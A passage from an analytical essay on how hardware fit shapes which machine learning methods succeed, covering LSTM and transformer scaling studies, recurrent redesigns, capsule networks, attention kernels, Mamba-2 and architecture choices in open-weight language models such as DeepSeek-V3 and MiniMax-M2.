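In an early comparison from OpenAI, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compared LSTMs and transformers that had equal numbers of weights and were trained on the same web text, with 1,024 tokens of context. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a text as well as the transformers did, but fell behind on later tokens. An LSTM has to fit everything it has read into a state of fixed size, while a transformer can look back at each earlier token. That difference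 explains the pattern better than low hardware utilisation, which would slow training at every position.

The team compared models with equal numbers of weights but did not match their total computation. Computation per token was fairly close, since both designs use each weight about once per token and attention's comparisons add little in large models. The team probably also put unequal effort into the two designs. According to the list of contributions, one person ran the LSTM experiments and four developed the optimised transformer code.

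Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, counted operations directly. They trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million, all on C4 with the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). For each design, they tried eight learning rates (the size of each change to the weights) at each of 11 model widths, then fitted a curve to choose the rate for every size.

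The best loss at each amount of computation C closely followed a power law:

- transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)
- LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The constant 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The transformer's larger exponent means that its loss falls faster as computation grows. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as many operations as the transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the minimum, and 29 times as many to reach 2.5 above it. This ratio grows about 2.4-fold each time the transformer's computation grows tenfold, according to the fitted curves.

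Utilisation has no effect on these ratios because the comparison counts operations, not time. In the formula, if a transformer runs at 40% of peak, an LSTM that makes 7.9 times less progress per operation would need 316% utilisation to keep up, which better kernels for the same chip could never achieve. On this evidence, the transformer's lead in learning per operation was larger than any plausible lead in utilisation, at least over a vanilla LSTM.

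The gap at larger scales is much less certain. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a factor of about 77 at 2017 levels of computation. For 2023 they estimate 352, using an older transformer recipe with a less efficient balance between model size and data. Their runs reached only about 10¹⁷ operations, so they had to extend the curves over five powers of ten to reach the 1.3 × 10²² operations used for the 2023 estimate. They estimate a combined gain of 3,360-fold from all the improvements they studied. When they changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the losses at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, this total ranged from 485 to 35,860.

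The LSTM also had handicaps. Its training sent the error signal back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformer could relate all 128 tokens of each text. The team used a plain one-layer LSTM and excluded later variants. They tested adding a second layer and adding dropout, and each made the results worse.

### Recurrent networks redesigned for parallel training

More recent work complicates the picture, because researchers have changed recurrent networks to suit the chips. In *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (2024), the change is small. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, updates its state h by

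h(t) = (1 − z(t)) × h(t−1) + z(t) × c(t)

where z is a gate and c is new information. In the original GRU, both depend on the previous state. In the new version, called minGRU, they depend only on the current token, so a chip can compute all of them at once. Each update then has the form v(t) = a(t) × v(t−1) + b(t), with a and b already known. Two updates combine into one of the same form:

v(2) = a(2)a(1) × v(0) + a(2)b(1) + b(2)

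A program can therefore combine neighbouring steps in pairs, as it can with a state-space model. The same paper makes a similar change to the LSTM. But the gates can then no longer depend on the network's previous state, which removes some of the ability to compute serially that distinguished ordinary recurrent networks from transformers.

The largest comparison of transformers with a redesigned LSTM is *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), by Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, including Sepp Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's inventors. It compared the redesigned LSTM, called xLSTM, with transformers of the Llama 2 design. The study drew on 672 training runs, with models of 80 million to 7 billion weights and 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens of filtered web text. In the main comparison, which covered almost five powers of ten in computation, xLSTM had the lower loss for the same number of operations.

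Beck and colleagues attribute this advantage to the computation that attention requires on long texts. Their standard length was 8,192 tokens, compared with 128 in Gundlach's study. At that length, xLSTM's memory update takes fewer operations than attention, which leaves more computation for the rest of the network. The best xLSTM for a given amount of computation was therefore larger than the best transformer. When the team compared the best models of each kind by size, their results fell close to the same line, so xLSTM's advantage seems to come from having more weights rather than from better performance per weight.

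This reverses the result for older LSTMs, but it doesn't vindicate the original design, because the large xLSTM models use only a memory cell that trains in parallel. They leave out the xLSTM family's other cell, which has to run in order. The training recipe came from an earlier xLSTM model, and three of the study's five authors work at NXAI, which develops xLSTM. The study compared only loss, not performance on practical tasks. It also matched operations, not training time, so it doesn't establish which design trains faster on a given chip.

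### Keeping the nonlinear step

Simplifying the recurrence is not the only way to train it in parallel. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, keep the nonlinear update and use Newton's method, a standard way to solve equations by repeated approximation. It treats the states at all positions as unknowns in one large system of equations:

1. Start with a guess for every state in the sequence.
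2. Replace each nonlinear update with a straight-line approximation around the current guess. The system then has the same form as a linear recurrence.
3. Solve that recurrence in parallel with the pairing method, in about log₂ L rounds for L tokens.
4. Use the solution as the next guess, and repeat until the states stop changing.

In principle the method might need as many repetitions as there are tokens, which would make it useless. Danieli and colleagues found that three were enough for every network they trained. For a text of 2,048 tokens, that means about 33 rounds of combining instead of 2,048 sequential steps. Their code ran up to 665 times as fast as a naive sequential version, though a well-tuned sequential kernel would have been a harder test.

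The approximations add matrix arithmetic, which would take too much computation with ordinary LSTM or GRU cells. The team therefore simplified the cells to make the matrices quick to multiply, much as Mamba's designers had done to suit their hardware. Their models with 7 billion weights predicted about as well as transformers and Mamba models of similar size. In the formula's terms, the method uses more operations per token to get much higher utilisation. Nonlinear recurrence evidently can work at this scale, but models of equal size may need different amounts of computation, so the result doesn't show which makes the most progress per operation.

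Another approach is to add recurrence to a transformer. *Latent Recurrent Transformer* (2026) compared an exact version, in which each token waits for the previous token's state, with an approximate one. The exact version gave the best predictions but needed 256 sequential steps for 256 tokens. The approximate version needed only three and kept about 75% of the improvement over an ordinary transformer. The rest was at most 0.004 bits per byte of text, so the full improvement was only about 0.016. The comparison used small models, with 8 or 12 layers, and short training runs because exact training was too slow at the main scale. Poor hardware fit therefore limited what the researchers could learn about the exact version, as CPUs had once limited research on deep networks.

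*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) reports that a recurrent model with two layers reached a loss of about 3.51, roughly the same as the best non-recurrent model, which had sixteen. Both used about the same computation per token, trained on the same number of tokens, and had similar amounts of earlier text available on average. Only the non-recurrent model could process all positions of a text in parallel during training. When two methods learn equally well per operation, how well each fits the hardware can decide which one wins. The recurrent model's two layers might still be an advantage when it generates text one token at a time.

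### The years of work on transformers

Comparing methods at equal numbers of operations controls for utilisation, but not for the years researchers have spent finding good learning rates, starting weights and model shapes for transformers. If that work explains much of the gap, the transformer's lead in progress per operation could be a result of its popularity, as in Arthur's model.

An experiment by Gundlach and colleagues counts against this explanation. They trained a transformer without four of the main improvements made since 2017, and its loss fell with an exponent of 0.089, compared with 0.093 for the modern version and 0.067 for the LSTM. Most of the transformer's scaling advantage over the LSTM therefore remained without those improvements. However, the experiment did not remove all the benefits of later research, because the older transformer still used a modern optimiser and its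 settings drew on later knowledge about how to scale transformers.

The same team admits that better settings might narrow the gap or even change the LSTM's exponent, because they found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They note that researchers long believed plain gradient descent was inherently worse for training transformers than Adam, the more elaborate optimiser most people use, until a later study found settings that made the difference very small. LSTMs might have similar undiscovered settings, but these would have to be worth a factor of 8 to 29 to close the measured gap.

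Hardware may also have helped the transformer in a way that none of these comparisons can measure. The transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with computation, so researchers needed large training runs to see how good it was, and its parallelism made those runs practical. On much slower hardware, the transformer would still have learned more per operation, but the difference would have been smaller and easier to overlook.

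In May 2017, a forecaster who knew that GPUs run parallel work efficiently could reasonably have predicted that ordinary LSTMs would become less widely used. They would probably have named convolutional networks as the successor, since these had just beaten Google's LSTM system and ran much faster. Many LSTM systems already used attention, but hardware fit gave no reason to prefer it to convolution. To find such a reason, the forecaster would have had to train both designs at several sizes and compare how quickly they improved.

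## Experiments with methods that suit current chips badly

Transformers and recurrent networks consist mainly of matrix products. Researchers have measured or estimated how much speed some other methods lose by relying less on matrix products. The cause of the loss matters more to a forecaster than its size, because a method that is slow for lack of a good kernel could become fast within months, while one that moves a lot of data for little arithmetic will stay slow until someone changes the method or the chips.

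### Capsule networks

An ordinary unit in a neural network outputs one number. A capsule is a group of units that together describe one object or part of an object. In *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* (Hinton, Sabour and Frosst, 2018), each capsule has one number for whether the object is present and a 4-by-4 matrix for its position relative to the viewer. A capsule that has detected a nose multiplies its matrix by a learned matrix to get a "vote" for where the whole face should be. Capsules for the eyes and mouth produce votes too, and a step called routing gives more influence to votes that agree.

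The matrices are far too small for a GPU to process efficiently. One vote takes about 128 operations and produces 16 numbers, or 32 bytes at 16 bits each. If the chip writes every vote to memory, the arithmetic intensity can't exceed 4 operations per byte, while an H100 needs about 295 to run at full speed. To avoid this limit, someone would have to write a kernel that combines the votes on the chip without writing them to memory.

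While working on capsules at Google, Paul Barham and Michael Isard found that capsule operations run badly on accelerators, as Hooker noted. They described the problem in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019). They tried compilers that generate new kernels automatically, including PlaidML and Tensor Comprehensions (Vasilache, Zinenko and colleagues, 2018). According to a summary of their paper by the blogger acolyer, Tensor Comprehensions took about 17 minutes to find a capsule kernel that beat one tuned by hand. But on an ordinary convolution, the kernel it found after an hour was still 8 times slower than it should have been.

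At seventeen minutes per kernel, a network with 20 unusual operations would need almost six hours of tuning, and more whenever the researcher changed the size of a layer. Barham and Isard found it easier and faster to build the operation out of standard functions in TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two most popular machine learning libraries. This meant copying and rearranging about 100 times as much data as the calculation required.

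Barham and Isard argue that kernels and programming languages keep each other from changing. Accelerators are hard to program, so engineers concentrate on a small set of large kernels, each of which requires its data in a fixed order. Barham and Isard would have liked a language in which programmers refer to the dimensions of their data by name, such as "height" or "channel", and the compiler picks the order. Such a language is hard to build on kernels that fix the order in advance, and engineers have little reason to write more flexible kernels because no popular language would use them. The relationship is similar to the one between typists and typewriter makers in David's account of QWERTY, except that both sides here are software.

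### How much of the slowness was bad code

Two Princeton students, Nair and Jiang (2018), tested part of this in a course project, *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions*. They tried to speed up the most popular PyTorch program for capsule networks on a GTX 1080 Ti, a gaming card. They used an earlier kind of capsule, which represents an object by a list of numbers instead of a matrix.

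Some of the generated kernels were much faster than the standard code on the forward pass. One that combined two steps ran 6.7 times as fast, and two others ran 4 to 5 times as fast. But training also needs a backward pass, and there the generated kernels did badly. One was 5 times faster than the standard code on the forward pass alone and 8 times slower when the backward pass was included. For the capsule convolution itself, the tuning program hung and never produced a usable kernel.

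Most of the improvement came from rewriting the program with standard PyTorch functions. For example, the original program ran eight separate convolutions and joined the results, but one larger convolution followed by a rearrangement gives the same answer.

| Version of the program (each row adds to the one above) | Training, seconds per 100 images | Running, seconds per 100 images |
|---|---|---|
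| Original | 0.203 | 0.092 |
| Reordered matrix product | 0.174 | 0.066 |
| Simpler normalisation in the routing step | 0.124 | 0.045 |
| One convolution instead of eight | 0.093 | 0.032 |
| Generated kernels | – | 0.024 |

So training became 2.2 times as fast without any new kernels. Anyone who had timed the original program would have blamed the GPU for delays caused by careless code. Nair and Jiang also found errors in two popular capsule programs, and warned that a faulty network can still score well on handwritten digits. An unpopular method's reputation may therefore be based on programs that are slow and partly wrong.

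This evidence doesn't show that capsules would have won on better chips. Researchers have kept trying to make them faster. *An Algorithm for Routing Vectors in Sequences* (2022) describes a form of routing that cuts memory use and computation by orders of magnitude. The survey *Learning with Capsules* (2022) also lists several forms of routing that need less computation, but it notes that the voting step is slow too and describes a version that runs well on current hardware as a breakthrough yet to come. Capsules have had some chance to improve since 2018 and have not displaced other vision networks. This is only weak evidence against them, because the voting step has never had a good kernel.

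### Moving software between chips

*The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023) went beyond single methods such as capsule networks and tested the functions that researchers use to build all kinds of methods. The team sampled 63 to 65 functions from each of three libraries, TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX (Google's newer library), mixing the most popular functions with random picks from every level of popularity. They then ran each library's own tests on an NVIDIA T4 GPU and a third-generation TPU. Hooker was on the team, so the study is partly an attempt to quantify her own argument.

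| Library | Functions that failed at least partly on the GPU | Functions that failed at least partly on the TPU | Working functions that were slower on the TPU | Largest slowdown on the TPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% | 96% | 121 times |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% | 100% | 6,040 times |
| JAX | 2% | 3% | 8% | 1.7 times |

Of the 43 PyTorch functions that worked on both chips, 35 ran more than 10 times slower on the TPU. The function that slowed most, which finds the order of a list of numbers, went from 0.16 milliseconds to almost a second. PyTorch's two-dimensional convolution, which is mostly matrix arithmetic, took only 1.5 times as long.

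The JAX results show that TPUs can also be fast at operations other than matrix products. On the same TPU, 56 of 61 JAX functions ran faster than on the GPU, and the biggest gains included square roots and cosines. Google designed JAX together with the TPU's compiler, while PyTorch's TPU support came later in a separate library. The samples contain different functions, so the libraries aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this large between two libraries on one chip must come mostly from software.

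The slowdowns overstate the delay a researcher would see in a long training run. Each test was short, so the time includes compiling the function and moving data to the chip, which a real run does rarely or in the background. A partial failure may also be minor, such as a slightly wrong answer because TPUs store numbers less precisely. The software dates from 2022 and early 2023. The failures are stronger evidence than the timings, because over 60% of those in TensorFlow and JAX involved functions that nobody had written for that chip.

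The most popular functions sometimes failed more often than the rest, although they should fail least often if more users attract more work. Among PyTorch's 20 most popular functions, 46% failed on the TPU, compared with 44% overall, and TensorFlow's top 20 failed more often on the GPU than its other functions did. Functions were more likely to work when the library and the chip had been designed for each other. In terms of Arthur's model, one company's decision to support a combination seems to have mattered more than the number of people using a function.

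### Zeros the chip can't skip

A trained network usually contains many weights that hardly affect its output. Pruning sets these weights to zero, which should save work because multiplications by zero can be skipped, but whether it saves time depends on where the zeros are.

Sparsity is unstructured if the zeros can be anywhere among the weights. A program then has to store the position of every remaining weight and look it up. Tensor Cores can't skip scattered zeros, so the simplest approach is to use the GPU's ordinary circuits, which on an A100 do 16-bit arithmetic at a quarter of the Tensor Cores' speed. If half the weights are zero, the chip does half the work at a quarter of the speed, which takes twice as long as leaving the zeros in and using the Tensor Cores. Even if looking up the remaining weights took no time, 75% of the weights would have to be zero for the two methods to take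 equally long.

NVIDIA's chips since the A100 support one fixed pattern, called 2:4, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. The chip skips these zeros, which doubles its peak speed. In a row of eight weights, there are 70 ways to keep four, but only 36 fit the pattern.

The pattern saves memory too. Four 16-bit weights normally take 64 bits. Under 2:4 they take 36, because only two are stored, each with 2 bits to record its position. An unstructured matrix that is half zeros saves no space if it uses 16 bits to record each position. At 90% zeros, it takes a fifth of the space of the full matrix, and its arithmetic could run up to 2.5 times as fast on an A100, compared with 2 times for 2:4. By designing the chip to speed up 2:4, NVIDIA's designers in effect decided which kind of sparse network would be worthwhile on it. Unstructured sparsity helps only at extreme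 levels, so a researcher whose method works best at 50 or 60% zeros gains little or nothing from it.

### Graph networks

Graph neural networks raise a similar problem. A graph is a set of nodes with links between some of them, such as atoms joined by chemical bonds. In each layer of the network, each node updates its numbers using those of its neighbours. Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, shows that a transformer does the same on a graph in which every word is linked to every other. The equations for attention match those of a graph network that weights each node's neighbours, except for which nodes count as neighbours.

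Joshi concludes that transformers are graph networks "currently winning the hardware lottery". A transformer compares all pairs of tokens in a few dense matrix products, whereas an ordinary graph network has to look up each node's neighbours and fetch their data from scattered places in memory. He says this makes graph networks orders of magnitude slower to train, except on very sparse graphs and those with billions of nodes, but he gives no measurements.

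A rough calculation supports both the claim and the exception. Suppose a graph has n nodes with k neighbours each. The dense version, which links every node to every other, does n/k times as much arithmetic as the sparse version when adding up the neighbours' numbers. But the sparse version performs only one multiplication and one addition for each 2-byte number it fetches, or 1 operation per byte, which limits an H100 to 0.34% of its peak speed. If the dense version ran at full speed, it would finish first whenever n/k was below about 295. For a molecule with 30 atoms and two bonds per atom, n/k is 15, so the dense version would win easily. For a social network with a million members and 100 friends each, n/k is 10,000, so the sparse version would win despite using the chip poorly.

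The calculation leaves out accuracy and covers only this one step, while graph networks also contain ordinary matrix products that run well. Joshi notes that transformers can find useful links missing from the given graph, such as those between distant parts of a folded protein, and that with enough training they can learn which neighbours matter. His case is therefore weaker evidence for a hardware lottery than his phrase suggests, since transformers may also learn better. Graph networks are still widely used for molecules, recommendations and travel times, where the links carry real information.

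### Rewriting attention

Engineers can often make a method suit a chip better without changing what it computes. Attention is the most important example because it is the transformer's central operation, yet it ran far below the chip's peak speed for years.

An attention unit might represent each token in an 8,192-token text by 128 numbers. The obvious program multiplies queries by keys and writes the resulting table of 67 million scores to memory. It then reads the scores back, turns them into proportions, writes those out, and reads them again to average the values. Each of these four transfers moves 134 megabytes, while the queries, keys, values and final results together come to only 8.4 megabytes. With n tokens and d numbers per token, the two matrix products take about 4n²d operations and the four transfers move 8n² bytes, so the intensity is d/2, or 64 operations per byte in this example.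 At that intensity, an H100 could reach at most 22% of its peak speed, however long the text.

FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids these trips by working through the table in small blocks that fit in the chip's fast memory. The proportions have to add up to one, but a running average lets the program compute the result without keeping all the scores. Suppose the first two tokens have weights of 2 and 6 and values of 10 and 20. Their average is (2×10 + 6×20)/8 = 17.5. If the next token has a weight of 8 and a value of 40, the new average is (8×17.5 + 8×40)/16 = 28.75. This update needs only the old average and the old total weight, along with the new token's weight and value.

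The result is the same as before, apart from rounding. In the backward pass, FlashAttention does extra arithmetic because it recalculates the scores instead of reading them from memory, but it is still faster. Dao's team reported training GPT-2, an early language model, up to three times as fast as common programs did on texts of about 1,000 tokens. The gain was 15% on another model, BERT, for which engineers had already written record-setting code. As with the capsule network, the size of the speed-up depends as much on the old program as on the new one.

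Toulme remarks in *From JAX to VLIW*, a personal blog post about TPU software, that FlashAttention exists because no compiler found the trick automatically. Nobody published the trick in this form until five years after the first transformer. By then the transformer had already won in language, so its success can't have depended on perfect kernels. The transformer only needed to be faster than its rivals on the kernels of 2017, and its popularity then made further work on attention worthwhile.

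Changing the method along with the kernel can achieve more than changing the kernel alone. Lavin (2024) measured what share of an NVIDIA A5000's peak speed image networks reached. EfficientNet, a popular design that needs few operations, reached 5 to 8%. Lavin's own design, ConvFirst, reached 47 to 55% with kernels that combine several layers. ConvNeXt would have been slower than ConvFirst even at 100%. These figures are for running trained networks, and Lavin tuned the kernels for his own design, so they show what designing a network and its kernels together can achieve, but not which network is best.

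### From Mamba to Mamba-2

State-space models improved in both ways over about six months. Their fixed-size state should make them efficient, but Mamba, which Albert Gu and Dao introduced in late 2023, keeps a state of 16 numbers for every number in its input. For a layer 5,120 numbers wide reading 8,192 tokens, the input takes up 84 megabytes at 16 bits per number. Writing out the state at every position would take 1.3 gigabytes.

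Gu and Dao used the same remedy as FlashAttention. Their kernel loads the input into fast memory, computes the states there by combining neighbouring steps in parallel, and writes out only the results. It recalculates the states for the backward pass. They reported that it ran 20 to 40 times as fast as a standard PyTorch version. A forecaster who timed only the standard version in 2023 would have dismissed the method as too slow.

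The kernel still couldn't use Tensor Cores, because combining the steps involves no large matrix products. On an A100, the ordinary circuits do 32-bit arithmetic at a sixteenth of the speed at which Tensor Cores multiply 16-bit matrices. Dao and Gu therefore changed the method itself in Mamba-2, published in 2024. In Mamba, each number in the state fades at its own rate. In Mamba-2, all the numbers in one block of the state fade at the same rate a(t):

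h(t) = a(t)·h(t−1) + B(t)·x(t), and the output is y(t) = C(t)·h(t)

Writing out the third output in full gives

y(3) = (C(3)·B(3))·x(3) + a(3)·(C(3)·B(2))·x(2) + a(3)·a(2)·(C(3)·B(1))·x(1)

This resembles attention, with C as the query, B as the key and x as the value, plus a factor that shrinks for older tokens. A program can therefore compute many outputs at once by multiplying matrices of C, B and x. Doing this for the whole text would make the computation grow with the square of the text's length, as it does in attention, so Mamba-2 divides the text into chunks. It uses matrix products within each chunk and passes only the state from one chunk to the next. A text of 8,192 tokens, for example, splits into 32 chunks of 256 tokens, which together need a thirty-second as many comparisons as full attention.

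Dao and Gu reported that the new layer ran 2 to 8 times as fast as Mamba's. It also made a larger state practical. To achieve this, they gave up the separate fading rates, so the chip affected what the method could express as well as how fast it ran.

These cases suggest that a forecaster could assess a slow method by comparing its measured speed with the roofline limit, which is the highest speed the best possible kernel could reach. If the limit is much higher than the measured speed, as for attention before 2022 or Mamba on its standard code, one capable person could make the method faster quickly. If the limit itself is low, as for a graph network that fetches scattered numbers, progress requires a new formula like Mamba-2's. Nobody can predict when such a formula will be found, but judging by Mamba-2, it will probably bring the method closer to the transformer's arithmetic.

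### Whether costs change what researchers study

These speed differences matter for the hardware lottery only if they affect what people work on. Some researchers have reported that they do. Barham and Isard wrote their paper because slow kernels had obstructed their own research, and in 2005 Steinkraus and colleagues ruled out several methods for their GPU because of how those methods used memory. But we can't tell from a few accounts how common this is.

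Bibliometric studies, which count and classify publications, cover the whole field. Joel Klinger and two co-authors analysed preprints and, according to a summary by Mince and colleagues, found that AI research had stagnated in recent years. Papers involving companies tended to cover a narrower range of subjects than academic papers and to have more influence. Mince and colleagues also cite work by Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed on the growing gap in access to computing power.

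That pattern fits the hardware explanation, but it fits others just as well. Researchers may have converged on deep learning because it worked better than earlier methods. Companies may study fewer subjects because they have products to sell. Unequal access to chips affects who can do research, and the people left out might work on unusual methods that need less computation, which would make the field more diverse.

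A stronger test would use a change in how easily researchers could run a method that had nothing to do with the method's promise. If a university handed out GPU time by lottery, one could compare what the winners and losers went on to study. Fast kernels offer a weaker version of this test. If slow speed had been holding a method back, papers about it should become more common soon after a fast kernel appears, most of all among groups with small budgets. A kernel for a method that had been known for years would be a better case than Mamba. Mamba's kernel and improved design appeared in the same paper, so either could explain a rise in interest.

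### Kernels written by AI

People have long wanted to automate kernel writing, and the compilers that Barham and Isard tested were one attempt. By 2022, newer compilers could produce efficient kernels in seconds by considering only block sizes that suit the chip. Language models can also work from a description and try different algorithms, whereas a compiler mostly rearranges the algorithm it is given.

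Early results were mixed. In KernelBench, a test published in early 2025, language models had to write GPU kernels for 250 tasks, and the best ones matched PyTorch's speed in fewer than 20% of them. Coding models have improved a great deal since then, so this is only a baseline. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose and test programs, had made a matrix-multiplication kernel 23% faster. The kernel is used to train Gemini models, and the speedup cut their total training time by 1%.

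AlphaEvolve tuned a kernel for a common method. Google probably started there because saving even 1% of a very large training bill is a lot of money. *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (2025) instead describes AI agents that write the basic functions a library needs on specialised machine learning chips. This could fill gaps like those Mince's team found, where a function fails because nobody has written it for that chip. The task suits agents because the library's existing tests can check their code. It would make leaving NVIDIA's GPUs easier, but mainly for methods built from functions that libraries already contain.

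Cheap kernels could help unusual methods more than common ones. Suppose an engineer charges $10,000 to write a kernel that halves a project's computing bill. A company that spends $100 million on training will pay, but a research group with a $5,000 budget for testing an unusual method won't, because it would save only $2,500. If an agent can do the same work for $100, the group will pay too. The company gains almost nothing from the lower price, since it would have bought the kernel anyway.

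An agent writing a kernel for a new method needs a correct program to compare it with, and the errors in published capsule code show that one may not exist. The agent also has to get the backward pass right, which is where automatic kernels failed for Nair and Jiang. Neither problem looks permanent, because a slow, simple program is enough for checking, and libraries such as PyTorch can work out its backward pass automatically.

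Better kernels can't raise the roofline, so a method with a low ceiling would still need a person or a system to find a different formula. Below that ceiling, making good kernels easy to produce would weaken one of the main sources of increasing returns in machine learning, the fast code that a popular method's users write and later users inherit. In Arthur's model, a smaller benefit from each adoption delays lock-in and makes the method with broader appeal more likely to win. Which method wins next would then depend less on who wrote a good kernel first and more on how well each method learns and how high its ceiling is, both of which a forecaster can estimate in advance.

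## Language models in use: which designs developers chose

Companies that train large language models pay for every hour a chip sits idle, so their designs should show how much hardware fit matters when a lot of money is at stake. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about the architecture of their leading models, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained weights and usually a technical report. Many of these developers are Chinese companies that have had to work with fewer or slower chips than their American rivals, and they may care more about hardware fit than the industry as a whole.

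### Mixture-of-experts models

In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through all the weights of every fully connected stage. A mixture-of-experts model splits each stage into many smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2024, has 256 experts in a typical layer. Each token goes to 8 of them and to one more that all tokens share. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token.

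This saves a lot of arithmetic. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that training the model takes about 250 billion operations per token. A Qwen model from Alibaba with 72 billion weights, all of which it uses for every token, takes 394 billion, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights takes 2,448 billion.

Developers chose mixture-of-experts models even though they use the hardware less fully, because they get a better model from the same amount of computation. To run at full speed, an H100 has to apply each weight it reads to about 300 tokens. If the router spreads tokens evenly, each expert in DeepSeek-V3 receives one token in 32, so a batch needs roughly 9,500 tokens to reach that level. The experts also don't fit on one chip, so tokens have to travel between chips twice in every layer.

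MiniMax, another Chinese company, measured part of this gain. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) compares two small models, each with 17.8 billion weights, 2 billion of them active per token. One uses 2 of its 32 experts for each token, and the other uses 8 of 128 smaller experts. The model with smaller experts scored 24.1% on a mathematics test, compared with 19.6% for the other model, and 32.5% on a programming test, compared with 29.7%. It gained only 0.4 points on general knowledge.

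### How DeepSeek worked around slow links

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made with slower links to comply with regulations. Each machine holds eight chips. A chip can send 200 gigabytes per second to the others in its machine, but only 50 to chips in other machines.

Suppose the 256 experts are spread over eight machines, 32 on each. In the worst case, a token's 8 experts are all on different machines, and its data has to cross the slow network eight times. If several of the experts are on the same machine, the sender can transmit one copy, which is then passed on over the fast internal links. Network time therefore depends on the number of machines, so DeepSeek changed the router to choose experts on at most four. With random choices, a token would need 5.3 machines on average, so the cap cuts network traffic by about a quarter or more.

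The cap rules out many combinations of experts for reasons unrelated to language, which makes it a clear case of hardware shaping a model. The hardware had this weakness partly because of export policy, so someone who had read only NVIDIA's plans for its main products would not have predicted it.

Developers also dropped at least one promising idea because of hardware. Zhao and colleagues developed a number format that stores values on a logarithmic scale. In tests on models with about 7 billion weights, an 8-bit version was more accurate than the standard 8-bit formats. But converting to and from the format on the GPU could add 50 to 100% to the communication time, so they left it out of the final system and asked chip makers to support such conversions.

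*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a successor that drops the cap on machines. Its largest model has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion per token. DeepSeek wrote a kernel that divides the experts into small groups and computes one group while the data for the next is still arriving. On NVIDIA and Huawei chips, this made ordinary use of the model 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong versions that handled the steps separately.

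DeepSeek also calculated when this overlap hides the communication completely. For the largest model, each byte sent between chips comes with 6,144 operations. Computation can therefore cover the transfer time if

arithmetic speed ÷ link speed ≤ 6,144 operations per byte

A chip running at the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second would need a link of 161 gigabytes per second, about three times the speed of V3's connections between machines. Faster 8-bit arithmetic would need more. Removing the cap therefore probably required faster links as well as a better kernel, unless the chips ran well below their peak. Either way, the developers kept the mixture-of-experts design and dropped the cap, which had been added for one generation of hardware.

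### Hybrids of linear and full attention

When a transformer writes text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache so it doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with the text, and the chip has to read it for every new token. Zhao and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 405B needs 516 kilobytes of cache per token, which comes to about 52 gigabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V3 needs only 70 kilobytes per token because it compresses the keys and values into one shorter list.

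Linear attention avoids the growing cache by keeping a memory of fixed size, as state-space models do. Developers rarely use it alone, because a fixed memory loses details that full attention could look up. They usually build hybrids, in which most layers use linear attention and the rest use full attention.

*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes several of these hybrids, in families that range from 1.2 billion to 397 billion weights. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, like its earlier Qwen3-Next, has three linear layers for every full-attention layer. Only the full-attention layers, a quarter of the total, have a cache that grows with the text, so on long texts the cache is about 75% smaller than with full attention throughout. Kimi Linear, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also replaces most full-attention layers with linear ones. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H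 combines attention layers with layers of the state-space model Mamba-2.

The linear layers in Qwen3.5 use Gated DeltaNet. Before storing a new value, the layer reads what its memory holds for that key and corrects only the difference. If the memory gives 7, the new value is 10 and the update strength is 0.5, the memory then gives 8.5. Older contents also fade, all at the same rate. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that Kimi Linear gives each dimension of the key its own fading rate, so the model can forget some kinds of information faster than others. Mamba-2's designers had dropped separate rates to gain speed, and Kimi Linear restores some of that flexibility in a different design.

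Whether linear attention is faster than full attention depends on the length of the text. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which linear attention processed more tokens per second only from about 8,000 tokens onwards. It therefore helps a company whose users give a model whole code repositories much more than one whose users ask short questions. The paper also notes that some recent models combine linear layers with sliding-window layers, which cover only the most recent tokens, rather than with full-attention layers. The memory these models use eventually stops growing as the text gets longer.

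### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

MiniMax was one of the first companies to use linear attention in a large model. *MiniMax-M1* describes a reasoning model that mixes linear and full attention and accepts up to a million tokens. MiniMax trained it in three weeks on 512 H800 GPUs using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The company reported a GPU rental cost of $534,700 and attributed part of the training efficiency to the hybrid design.

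Its next model, M2, used full attention in all 62 layers. Many users asked why, and MiniMax (2025) answered that efficient attention "still has some way to go" before it could definitely beat full attention in a real product. Haohai Sun, M2's pretraining lead, gives two kinds of reason in a version of the post titled *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

The first concerns quality. Small hybrid models had matched full-attention models on the standard tests of the time, but larger ones were clearly worse at reasoning that combines several facts. MiniMax created new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. Sun did not trust the result because nobody knew whether the new tests would still predict real performance in bigger models, and finding out would take a lot of computation.

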